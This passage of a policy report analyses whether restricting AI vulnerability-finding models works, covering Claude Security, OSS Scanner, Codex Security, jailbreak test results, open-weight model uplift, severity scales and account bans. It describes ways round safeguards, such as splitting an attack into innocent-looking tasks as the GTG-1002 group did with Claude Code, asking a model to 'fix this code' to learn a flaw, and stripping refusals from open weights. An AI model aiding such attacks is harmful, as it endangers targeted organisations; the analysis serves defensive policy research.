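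The model still reads code and documents that the user supplies, so the provider must also keep these from steering it. Anthropic says it and its partners have measures to keep the model within its intended task, but the announcement doesn't describe them.

### Claude Security, from repository to patch

Claude Security scans a company's own code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic opened it to Enterprise customers in April 2026, when it ran on Opus 4.7 (*Claude Security is now in public beta*, 2026). The scans moved to Mythos 5 in August. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, a company needs an Enterprise plan and a premium seat for each user, and an account owner has to turn the product on.

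Suppose the web shop has such a plan. An administrator connects the shop's source code repository. Claude reads the code and writes a threat model, a description of how attackers could reach the system and which risks matter. It then searches for vulnerabilities, which can take minutes or hours. The shop's staff can correct the threat model and add facts that the code doesn't show, such as who can reach a particular server. After this first scan, the product checks changes to the code.

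The tool looks for flaws like the invoice one. Anthropic's example of a missing access check is a request for an order that returns someone else's order. The finding would give the file and line numbers, rate the severity, recommend a fix, and explain how an attacker would reach and exploit the flaw. The severity would probably be "high" rather than "critical", because an attacker needs a login and can read invoices but not change them.

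When the developer clicks "Fix", the product opens Claude Code, which uses the models that the company already has there. So Mythos finds the flaw, and a more restricted model usually writes the patch. A person must review and approve the patch before it goes into the code. The product also has a chat window, but the team picks its model from those the organisation allows. Buying Claude Security therefore doesn't give anyone a way to talk to Mythos.

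This division works because repairing a known flaw is easier than finding a hard one. The second model starts with the flaw's location, an explanation and advice. The ordinary safeguards may still interrupt the repair, as they did for the engineer behind ./techtipsy.

Human approval protects the organization from a bad patch, but it does little to prevent misuse, because an attacker can read the finding and ignore the patch.

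Anthropic also offers a plugin that runs a similar scan inside Claude Code, using the user's own models instead of Mythos. Anthropic warns in its guide that Fable's classifiers flag some of the plugin's requests, which Claude Code then sends to an Opus model. A separate agent reviews every patch, and the user gets the patch only if that agent can confirm that it fixes the flaw, adds no new one and changes nothing else. Otherwise, the user gets a note explaining the problem. Anthropic is evidently willing to share the scanning procedure widely, and restricts only Mythos, the model that does it best.

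### What the other products return

Anthropic's partners are building Mythos 5 into their own security products. A repair tool might return suggested patches and give users no way to ask for an exploit. Such a tool could be stricter than Claude Security, whose findings describe the attack.

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner in October, a service that scans open-source projects for free. The company had found over 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in six months but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. Projects that join OSS Scanner get reports without waiting for that review. According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), the emailed reports explain each suspected flaw, give instructions for reproducing it and, when available, include a fix.

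Some of Anthropic's reports have included a working exploit. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, told Pogorelec's publication that these were particularly useful because an engineer can verify the flaw immediately. The reports that help maintainers most are therefore also the most dangerous if they leak. Setting the output's format in advance doesn't make it harmless, and OSS Scanner depends on sending its reports to the right people.

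OpenAI's *Codex Security* describes the company's counterpart, a research preview of the same name that connects to a customer's GitHub repositories, writes a threat model, tries to confirm suspected flaws in an isolated environment and proposes fixes. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, it can also produce working proofs of concept when it has an environment set up for the project. OpenAI also gives selected maintainers of critical open-source projects conditional access.

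| Product | Who can use it | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Security | Enterprise customers, for their own code | Findings with an account of the attack; patches through Claude Code |
| Partner products on Mythos 5 | The partners' customers | Whatever the product defines, such as patches or alerts |
| OSS Scanner | Accepted open-source projects | Reports with steps to reproduce the flaw, and sometimes a fix |
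| Codex Security | ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu, Business and Pro users; selected maintainers | Findings and proposed patches, sometimes with a proof of concept |

Codex Security follows much the same steps as Claude Security, but OpenAI presents it as a tool for finding and fixing flaws, not as a way to offer a model's results while withholding the model. It is relevant here mainly because its design shows that customers want the evidence as well as the patch.

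### Searching at full strength

A ban on flaw-finding has to stop the model from searching or hide what it found, and either can spoil the repair. In a product with a fixed function, the provider decides in advance what the search is for, who can start one and what the product returns, so the model can search at full ability. The provider doesn't have to estimate how hard a flaw is to find, as Anthropic's July policy required, or remove a skill that the model also needs for debugging.

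Claude Security also has no function for the later steps of an attack, such as breaking into a live system or getting the data out. This is a small obstacle for an attacker using the invoice flaw, but those steps could be most of the work of exploiting a flaw in a well-defended system.

### What a patch discloses

A tool that returns the fix but not the model cannot hide the flaw from the person who receives the fix, because the patch alone reveals it. In June, Anthropic wrote of security updates that "the patch itself provides a roadmap to the bug". Working out the flaw from an update used to be slow and require specialists, which gave users time to install the update.

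Defenders now have less time to install patches. *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (Axios, 2026) reports Anthropic research in which Mythos Preview turned newly disclosed vulnerabilities into working exploits in hours instead of weeks. Leaving the explanation out of a patch would do little to hinder an attacker with a model that capable.

How much the disclosure matters depends on who else runs the code. If the shop runs the only copy of its invoice page, the flaw is gone as soon as it installs the patch, and outsiders never see the change. An encryption library runs on many machines, and anyone can read its patch before most of them have installed it. Finding more flaws in such software means publishing more patches, and each one exposes users who are slow to update. Patches written by hand do the same, so this is a reason to distribute updates quickly rather than leave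 the flaws in place.

Withholding the explanation from the code's owner would achieve little, since the patch already reveals so much. A maintainer also needs the explanation to judge whether the patch is correct. Anthropic's decision to describe the attack in Claude Security's findings therefore seems right, provided that only the owner gets those findings.

Claude Security lets a company restrict who can see each project's list of unfixed flaws, but it isn't available under Anthropic's zero-data-retention terms. Anthropic points customers who need those terms to the plugin, so they don't get the scan by Mythos. The plugin can review proposed changes automatically on GitHub, but in a public repository such a review can reveal a live vulnerability to everyone.

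### Whose code it is

Under Anthropic's terms, customers may use Claude Security only on code that they own and have the rights to scan. They may not scan other people's code, including open-source projects that aren't part of their own codebase.

It is hard to check that a customer owns the code. Connecting a repository shows that the customer controls it, but the code inside could belong to someone else. Anthropic's setup instructions don't list proof of ownership among the requirements. The Enterprise contract helps somewhat, because a dishonest customer would be a known company with something to lose, but it would deter a casual thief more than a criminal group willing to set up a company.

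The rule also excludes honest work, such as an independent researcher's search for flaws in an open-source library.

The core maintainers of an open-source project can apply for OSS Scanner, and Anthropic decides case by case. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* lists the factors it considers, including the project's age, number of users and exposure to attack. Ownership is easier to establish than for a private company's code, because an established project has a public record of who runs it. New projects typically don't qualify, and Anthropic intends the service for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, so maintainers with the least time for security may not get access.

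### Why ordinary debugging doesn't fit

For the shop's developer, a fixed product has one clear advantage over access for verified users, because she wouldn't have needed to know that her billing problem was a security problem. If the shop had been running Claude Security, the missing ownership check might have appeared in its findings before the first customer complained.

But the product looks only for vulnerabilities. If the invoices had the wrong totals, she would have to describe the problem to an ordinary coding agent, under the ordinary safeguards. The same goes for the crash at Millennium, whose engineers wanted to know the cause rather than get a list of security findings.

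Debugging also involves a lot of back and forth. A developer reports a symptom, the agent tries something, and she replies that the fault now appears only on certain days. A provider could limit the output to patches and tests, but it can't set the input in advance without losing the information needed for the repair. If it accepts any code and any description, the user can steer the model again.

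A repair service that accepted free-form requests and returned only patches would prevent some misuse, because it wouldn't write malware or attack a live system. But it would be poor at withholding hard-to-find flaws, because anyone could submit someone else's code, ask the service to "fix this code", and learn the flaw from the patch. To prevent this, the provider would need to know who owned the code, and most developers who want help with a bug have never had to prove ownership.

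### Accuracy, use and misuse

The best accuracy figures come from Anthropic's open-source work. Penetration testers examined 97 findings from an early version of OSS Scanner, all rated high or critical, in 48 projects. Pogorelec reports that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. The rate of false alarms was very low, but these figures don't measure how many flaws the scanner missed. Anthropic also acknowledges that reports can overstate a flaw's severity or be wrong about what a project considers safe.

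Results from Anthropic's wider search of open-source software are similar. By November 2, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 possible vulnerabilities and confirmed 94.2 percent of those they reviewed, according to Anthropic's public tally. The confirmed flaws include duplicates and some that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The firms also prioritized the more serious findings, so the rate may not hold for the rest.

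Repairs are much further behind. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers and knew of patches for 629, about 12 percent. Some reports were recent, and patches take time, but the shortage of people to handle findings isn't new. TNW (2026) reported that Glasswing's models had found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in a month and that patching couldn't keep pace.

*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. OSS Scanner is faster because it leaves that checking to maintainers. With one invalid finding in 97, this may suit a well-staffed project, but maintainers still need time to understand each correct report and fix the bug.

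ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Launches Codex Security, Scanning 1.2 Million Code Commits* (2026) reports that Codex Security found 792 critical vulnerabilities in 1.2 million commits. These figures show that people used the product at scale, but not what share of the critical flaws it caught.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published figures on attempts to misuse these products, or on how many customers scanned code they didn't own. There is also no published comparison of what an attacker could do with Claude Security and with direct access to Mythos. Anthropic could run one by giving two groups of testers the same unfamiliar programs, with one group using Claude Security and the other using Mythos directly, and counting the working exploits each group produced. That would measure how much the fixed output format protects against an attacker who already has the finding.

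## Whether the blocked capability can be obtained anyway

An attacker who wants a model's help finding vulnerabilities can try to bypass a restricted model's safeguards or use another model, such as a rival company's or an open-weight one. The provider controls only its own safeguards, and even perfect ones would not stop an attacker who can get the same help elsewhere.

### Tests of the safeguards

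CNAS calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text gets a model to answer many different forbidden requests. A narrow jailbreak works on only one request or a few. The difference matters because most attacks take several steps. An attacker has to find a universal jailbreak only once, but with a narrow one may have to find a new one at each step the model refuses.

CNAS reports that testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. For Fable 5, they had a jailbreak within hours that worked in single exchanges, and within days they extended it to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. CNAS doesn't say whether the Fable jailbreak was universal.

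SC Media reports that outsiders in Anthropic's public bug bounty spent an estimated 1,000 hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards and found no universal jailbreak.

| Model | Who tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | AISI | Universal jailbreak within six hours |
| Fable 5 | AISI | Jailbreak within hours, extended to agent tasks within days |
| Fable 5 | Bug bounty participants | Two task-specific jailbreaks in about 100,000 attempts |
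| Fable 5 | Anthropic, automated attacks | 5.4% succeeded, against 56.6% for Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | No evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, cyber jailbreak tests | Refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol |

AISI's testers may have been more skilled than the bounty hunters, or AISI's jailbreak may have been too narrow to count as universal. Anthropic also said at launch that it had seen no successful jailbreak of its production system on complex, realistic tasks. This seems inconsistent with AISI's result on agent tasks, unless those tasks were simple or AISI tested a different version.

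Readers can't use the percentages to rank the companies, because each company wrote its own tests. Anthropic described most of its automated tasks as simple and unlike real attacks. OpenAI attributes Astra's score to changes in the model's training, so OpenAI's classifiers might stop some requests that Astra didn't refuse. Anthropic's statement about Fable 5.1 means only that the company hasn't found a jailbreak of the worst kind.

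Safeguards seem to be getting harder to break. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. But AISI found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it tested.

All these testers were trying to get help that the provider's policy forbids. A thief with a copy of the shop's code may not need a jailbreak, because the policies allow a request to fix wrong invoices. A block can itself hint that a file contains a flaw, and CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes that defenders interpret and act on such hints.

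### An attack in innocent-looking parts

In November 2025, Anthropic published a report on a hacking group that it called GTG-1002 and believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. It disguised the work as legitimate security testing and split it into tasks that each looked innocent. Anthropic estimated that the model carried out 80 to 90 percent of the campaign.

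Linder and colleagues worried that their own framework judges each prompt alone, and the case shows that this is a practical problem. The case is weaker evidence about current safeguards, because the group used a 2025 model without Fable's classifiers. OpenAI says its safeguards have since become better at taking account of context from other conversations, but it gives no separate result for attacks split up this way.

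Splitting the work into separate requests is especially hard to detect in programming, because each request can be a complete and ordinary task, such as finding out why a customer sees the wrong invoice. Even a filter that checked all of the attacker's requests might find only ordinary tasks.

### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026, AISI compared the cybersecurity skills of open-weight models with those of closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short tasks, covering skills such as vulnerability research, and a set of simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack. The attack on one network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

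| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | Similar to Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
| 32-step attack | Got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier | Got less far than Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |
| Cost of one run on a simulated network | About $46 | $1.19 |

The same run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. AISI concluded that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, reached a similar result for general abilities, likening GLM-5.2 to a model OpenAI had released about six months earlier.

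The gap could widen again. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cybersecurity skill that AISI had ever measured, and AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps. But AISI probably underrated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

A test from the same month made the gap look larger. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, which gives a model a vulnerability and measures whether it can develop a complete exploit. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top US models averaged 76.2 percent.

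K3 scored 33.3 percent on Moonshot's own exploitation test, close to its ExploitBench score. Three months later, K3.1 Pro scored 81 percent on Moonshot's test. If K3.1 Pro improved as much on ExploitBench, it would have roughly caught up with the US models of July. This is only a guess, since the two tests differ, but it fits a gap of a few months better than a gap of years.

### What public weights mean for a provider's block

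Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in early November. As AsiaOne explains, a developer that releases weights loses much of its power to restrict access, monitor use and update safeguards. The remaining safeguards are mostly the model's trained refusals, which AISI says people with the weights can often reverse easily. In AISI's own tests, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro rarely refused, and the refusals didn't stop the testers.

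This limits what any other company can achieve by blocking the capability. If K3.1 Pro can find a certain flaw, Anthropic and OpenAI can no longer stop anyone who can run K3.1 Pro from finding it. K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion parameters and needs expensive hardware, which keeps out some amateurs, but an attacker can rent the hardware.

Governments could try to reduce the supply. According to AsiaOne, China proposed in October to ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and restrict exports of AI tools that help find vulnerabilities. The draft was still open for comment, and no such rule could remove copies people have already downloaded.

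CyberScoop reported in November 2026 that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

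Besides open-weight models, other publicly available models can substitute for a restricted one. In May, Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos at finding flaws, although anyone could use GPT-5.5 and only selected partners could use Mythos. He also cited an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well when its user supplied more scaffolding, meaning the instructions and tools around the model. Experts can therefore make up for a weaker model with their own skill, so restricting the best model hinders them less than it hinders beginners.

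### Uplift

Uplift, the help a model gives beyond what other tools already allow, connects the two options. Suppose we could score an attacker's ability from 0 to 100. Let *F* be the score with the full, unrestricted model, *G* the score with whatever the attacker can get from the restricted model, including by jailbreaking it, and *A* the score with the best alternative. The attacker will use the better of the available options, so the restriction withholds:

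max(*F*, *A*) − max(*G*, *A*)

If *F* is 90, *G* is 30 and *A* is 40, the restriction lowers the attacker's score by 50 points. A universal jailbreak that raised *G* to 90 would shrink that reduction to zero. A new open-weight model that raised *A* to 80 would shrink it to 10, even if nobody bypassed the restriction.

Fable's fallback to Opus 4.8 makes *G* easier to estimate. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus on cybersecurity tasks, while Mythos 5 scored far higher on tests such as exploit development. So for users without a jailbreak, the restriction withheld roughly the difference in cybersecurity capability between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was right, the restriction withheld almost none of what Amazon's testers got from "fix this code".

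The strongest models of late 2026 have more capability to withhold. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network whose designers had planted no way in. Both Astra models solved it. AISI had switched off their cybersecurity safeguards, so the result measures *F*, not *G*. A score for an open-weight model on the same network would have given an estimate of *A*, but AISI published none.

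Companies already use uplift to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum quotes Amazon's threshold, which requires material uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools" for a moderately skilled person. The Forum says its members haven't agreed on how much uplift is significant. It also says most of their thresholds concern low-skilled attackers and generally leave out the highly skilled groups that could do the most harm.

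### Two ways to rate a jailbreak

In July 2026, Anthropic proposed a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). Raters score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores to get one of five levels: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

CNAS had proposed four axes of its own in June. They overlap with Anthropic's but don't match exactly.

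| Matter being rated | Anthropic's axis | CNAS's axis |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of what the jailbreak unlocks, compared with what attackers already have | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| Range of requests or targets it works on | Breadth of capability gain | Universality |
| Whether it works in one exchange, a conversation or a long agent task | No separate axis | Depth |
| Effort and skill needed to turn it into a working attack | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
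| How easily other people can get hold of it | Discoverability | Diffusion |

If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero on Anthropic's scale, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad or well known it is. This is why, in Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that would have been serious in December 2021 gets CJS-0 today.

CNAS likewise puts already-available capabilities at the low end of its "unlocks" axis, but that axis doesn't override the other three, and CNAS doesn't combine the four into a score. It cares more about who does the rating, and wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run the standing review process it recommended during the shutdown. Responses would range from fixing the jailbreak to cutting off public access.

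A summed score could misleadingly rank a public, easy jailbreak that unlocks slightly harmful help above a secret one that lets the model find a single devastating flaw. Anthropic allows for this by treating the calculated level as a minimum, which raters may raise if one output is severe enough on its own.

Raters may also raise the level if a jailbreak exploits "a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch". Katie Moussouris argued that "fix this code" relied on such a capability. Her view that nobody could fix the behaviour might raise the rating, although her view that it was harmless would lower it.

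Deciding what raters should test is also hard. How much capability someone gains from the request "fix this code" depends on the file, so a rating based on the outputs in one report may be too low for the technique as a whole. CNAS's proposal to test variants of each attack would help if the variants included harder code.

### Monitoring and account bans

A refused attacker can try again, so a low success rate protects little unless failed attempts have consequences. Suppose each request gets through with probability *s*, and each failed request leads to a ban with probability *d*. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting through before a ban is:

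*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*d*)

If we count every request that the model didn't refuse as a success, OpenAI's jailbreak tests give an *s* of 0.41 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.085 for Astra. Without bans, an attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds with either model. If one failure in ten leads to a ban, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being banned is 87 percent with Sol and 48 percent with Astra.

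The difference grows if an attack needs several forbidden steps. With five steps, the chance of completing them all on one account falls to 51 percent with Sol and 2.6 percent with Astra. A universal jailbreak would prevent most of this drop, because the later steps would no longer be separate attempts. The ban rate is invented, and real attackers can open new accounts or buy access from a reseller. Still, bans clearly make strong refusals more valuable.

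The GPT-6 Astra system card says that OpenAI also trained the model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Ordinary developers can then have a looser filter than users with a suspicious history. A developer flagged by mistake would have more of her repairs blocked, and OpenAI hasn't said how often that happens.

Monitoring can work even after the safeguards have failed. Anthropic ended the GTG-1002 campaign by detecting the activity, banning the accounts and notifying the affected organisations, though by then the group had already broken into some of them. A provider can do none of this when attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines. If it blocks so much that attackers switch to such a model, it can no longer monitor them.

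Monitoring would help less against the thief who has the shop's code. If the thief asks the model only to fix the invoice bug and does the rest by hand, the logs will contain one ordinary debugging session.

### Delay for attackers, burden for defenders

The strongest argument for restrictions is that they can help even if they are temporary. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Suppose that owners repair half of the remaining vulnerable copies of a program every two months. After four months a quarter of the copies would still be vulnerable, and an attacker delayed by seven months would find only about 9 percent still vulnerable.

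That benefit depends on defenders using the time to find the flaws, write patches and install them. By November, Anthropic knew of patches for only about 12 percent of the flaws it had reported to open-source maintainers. A restriction that also blocks maintainers' repair work delays the patches, which leaves defenders with less of the extra time it was meant to give them.

Critics such as Moussouris and Jaya Baloo think that restrictions mainly burden defenders. The AISI figures partly support this view. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so an attacker has little reason to pay for a restricted model, let alone spend hours jailbreaking it, for work DeepSeek can do. A block probably wouldn't delay anyone looking for a flaw as simple as the missing ownership check.

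Good open-weight models weaken the case for restrictions because attackers can switch to them, but they also make restrictions less harmful because defenders can switch too. The disagreement is therefore partly about which side can switch more easily. A criminal group can download whatever works, while a hospital's software team may need its legal department's approval to use a Chinese model. Most organisations also lack the equipment that Hugging Face had when it switched during the July break-in.

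The British findings about attackers fit either view. If recent attacks used cheap models and familiar techniques, the restrictions may have kept attackers from getting the strongest abilities, or attackers may never have needed those abilities because so many organisations neglect basic security.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Teams of equal skill would attack a test network using an unrestricted frontier model, the restricted version of that model, or the best open-weight model, along with any other tools they liked. Other teams would do ordinary repairs under the same three conditions. If the attackers did nearly as well with the open-weight model as with the unrestricted one, and the restricted model made repairs much slower, the critics would be right. If attackers could break in only with the unrestricted model, and repairs took about the same time in every group,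 the restrictions would be worth having. The experiment should include both beginners and experts, since experts can do more with a weak model.

Records of real attacks would also help if investigators noted which model the attackers used, whether it had refused them, and how much time passed between a closed model gaining an ability and criminals first using that ability. Anthropic's decision to allow flaw-finding in source code from September 2026 could serve as a natural experiment. If the earlier block had been holding attackers back, more of them should have started using Fable to find flaws after the change. A rise in attacks overall wouldn't be enough evidence, because better open-weight models came out that same autumn and could also have caused it.
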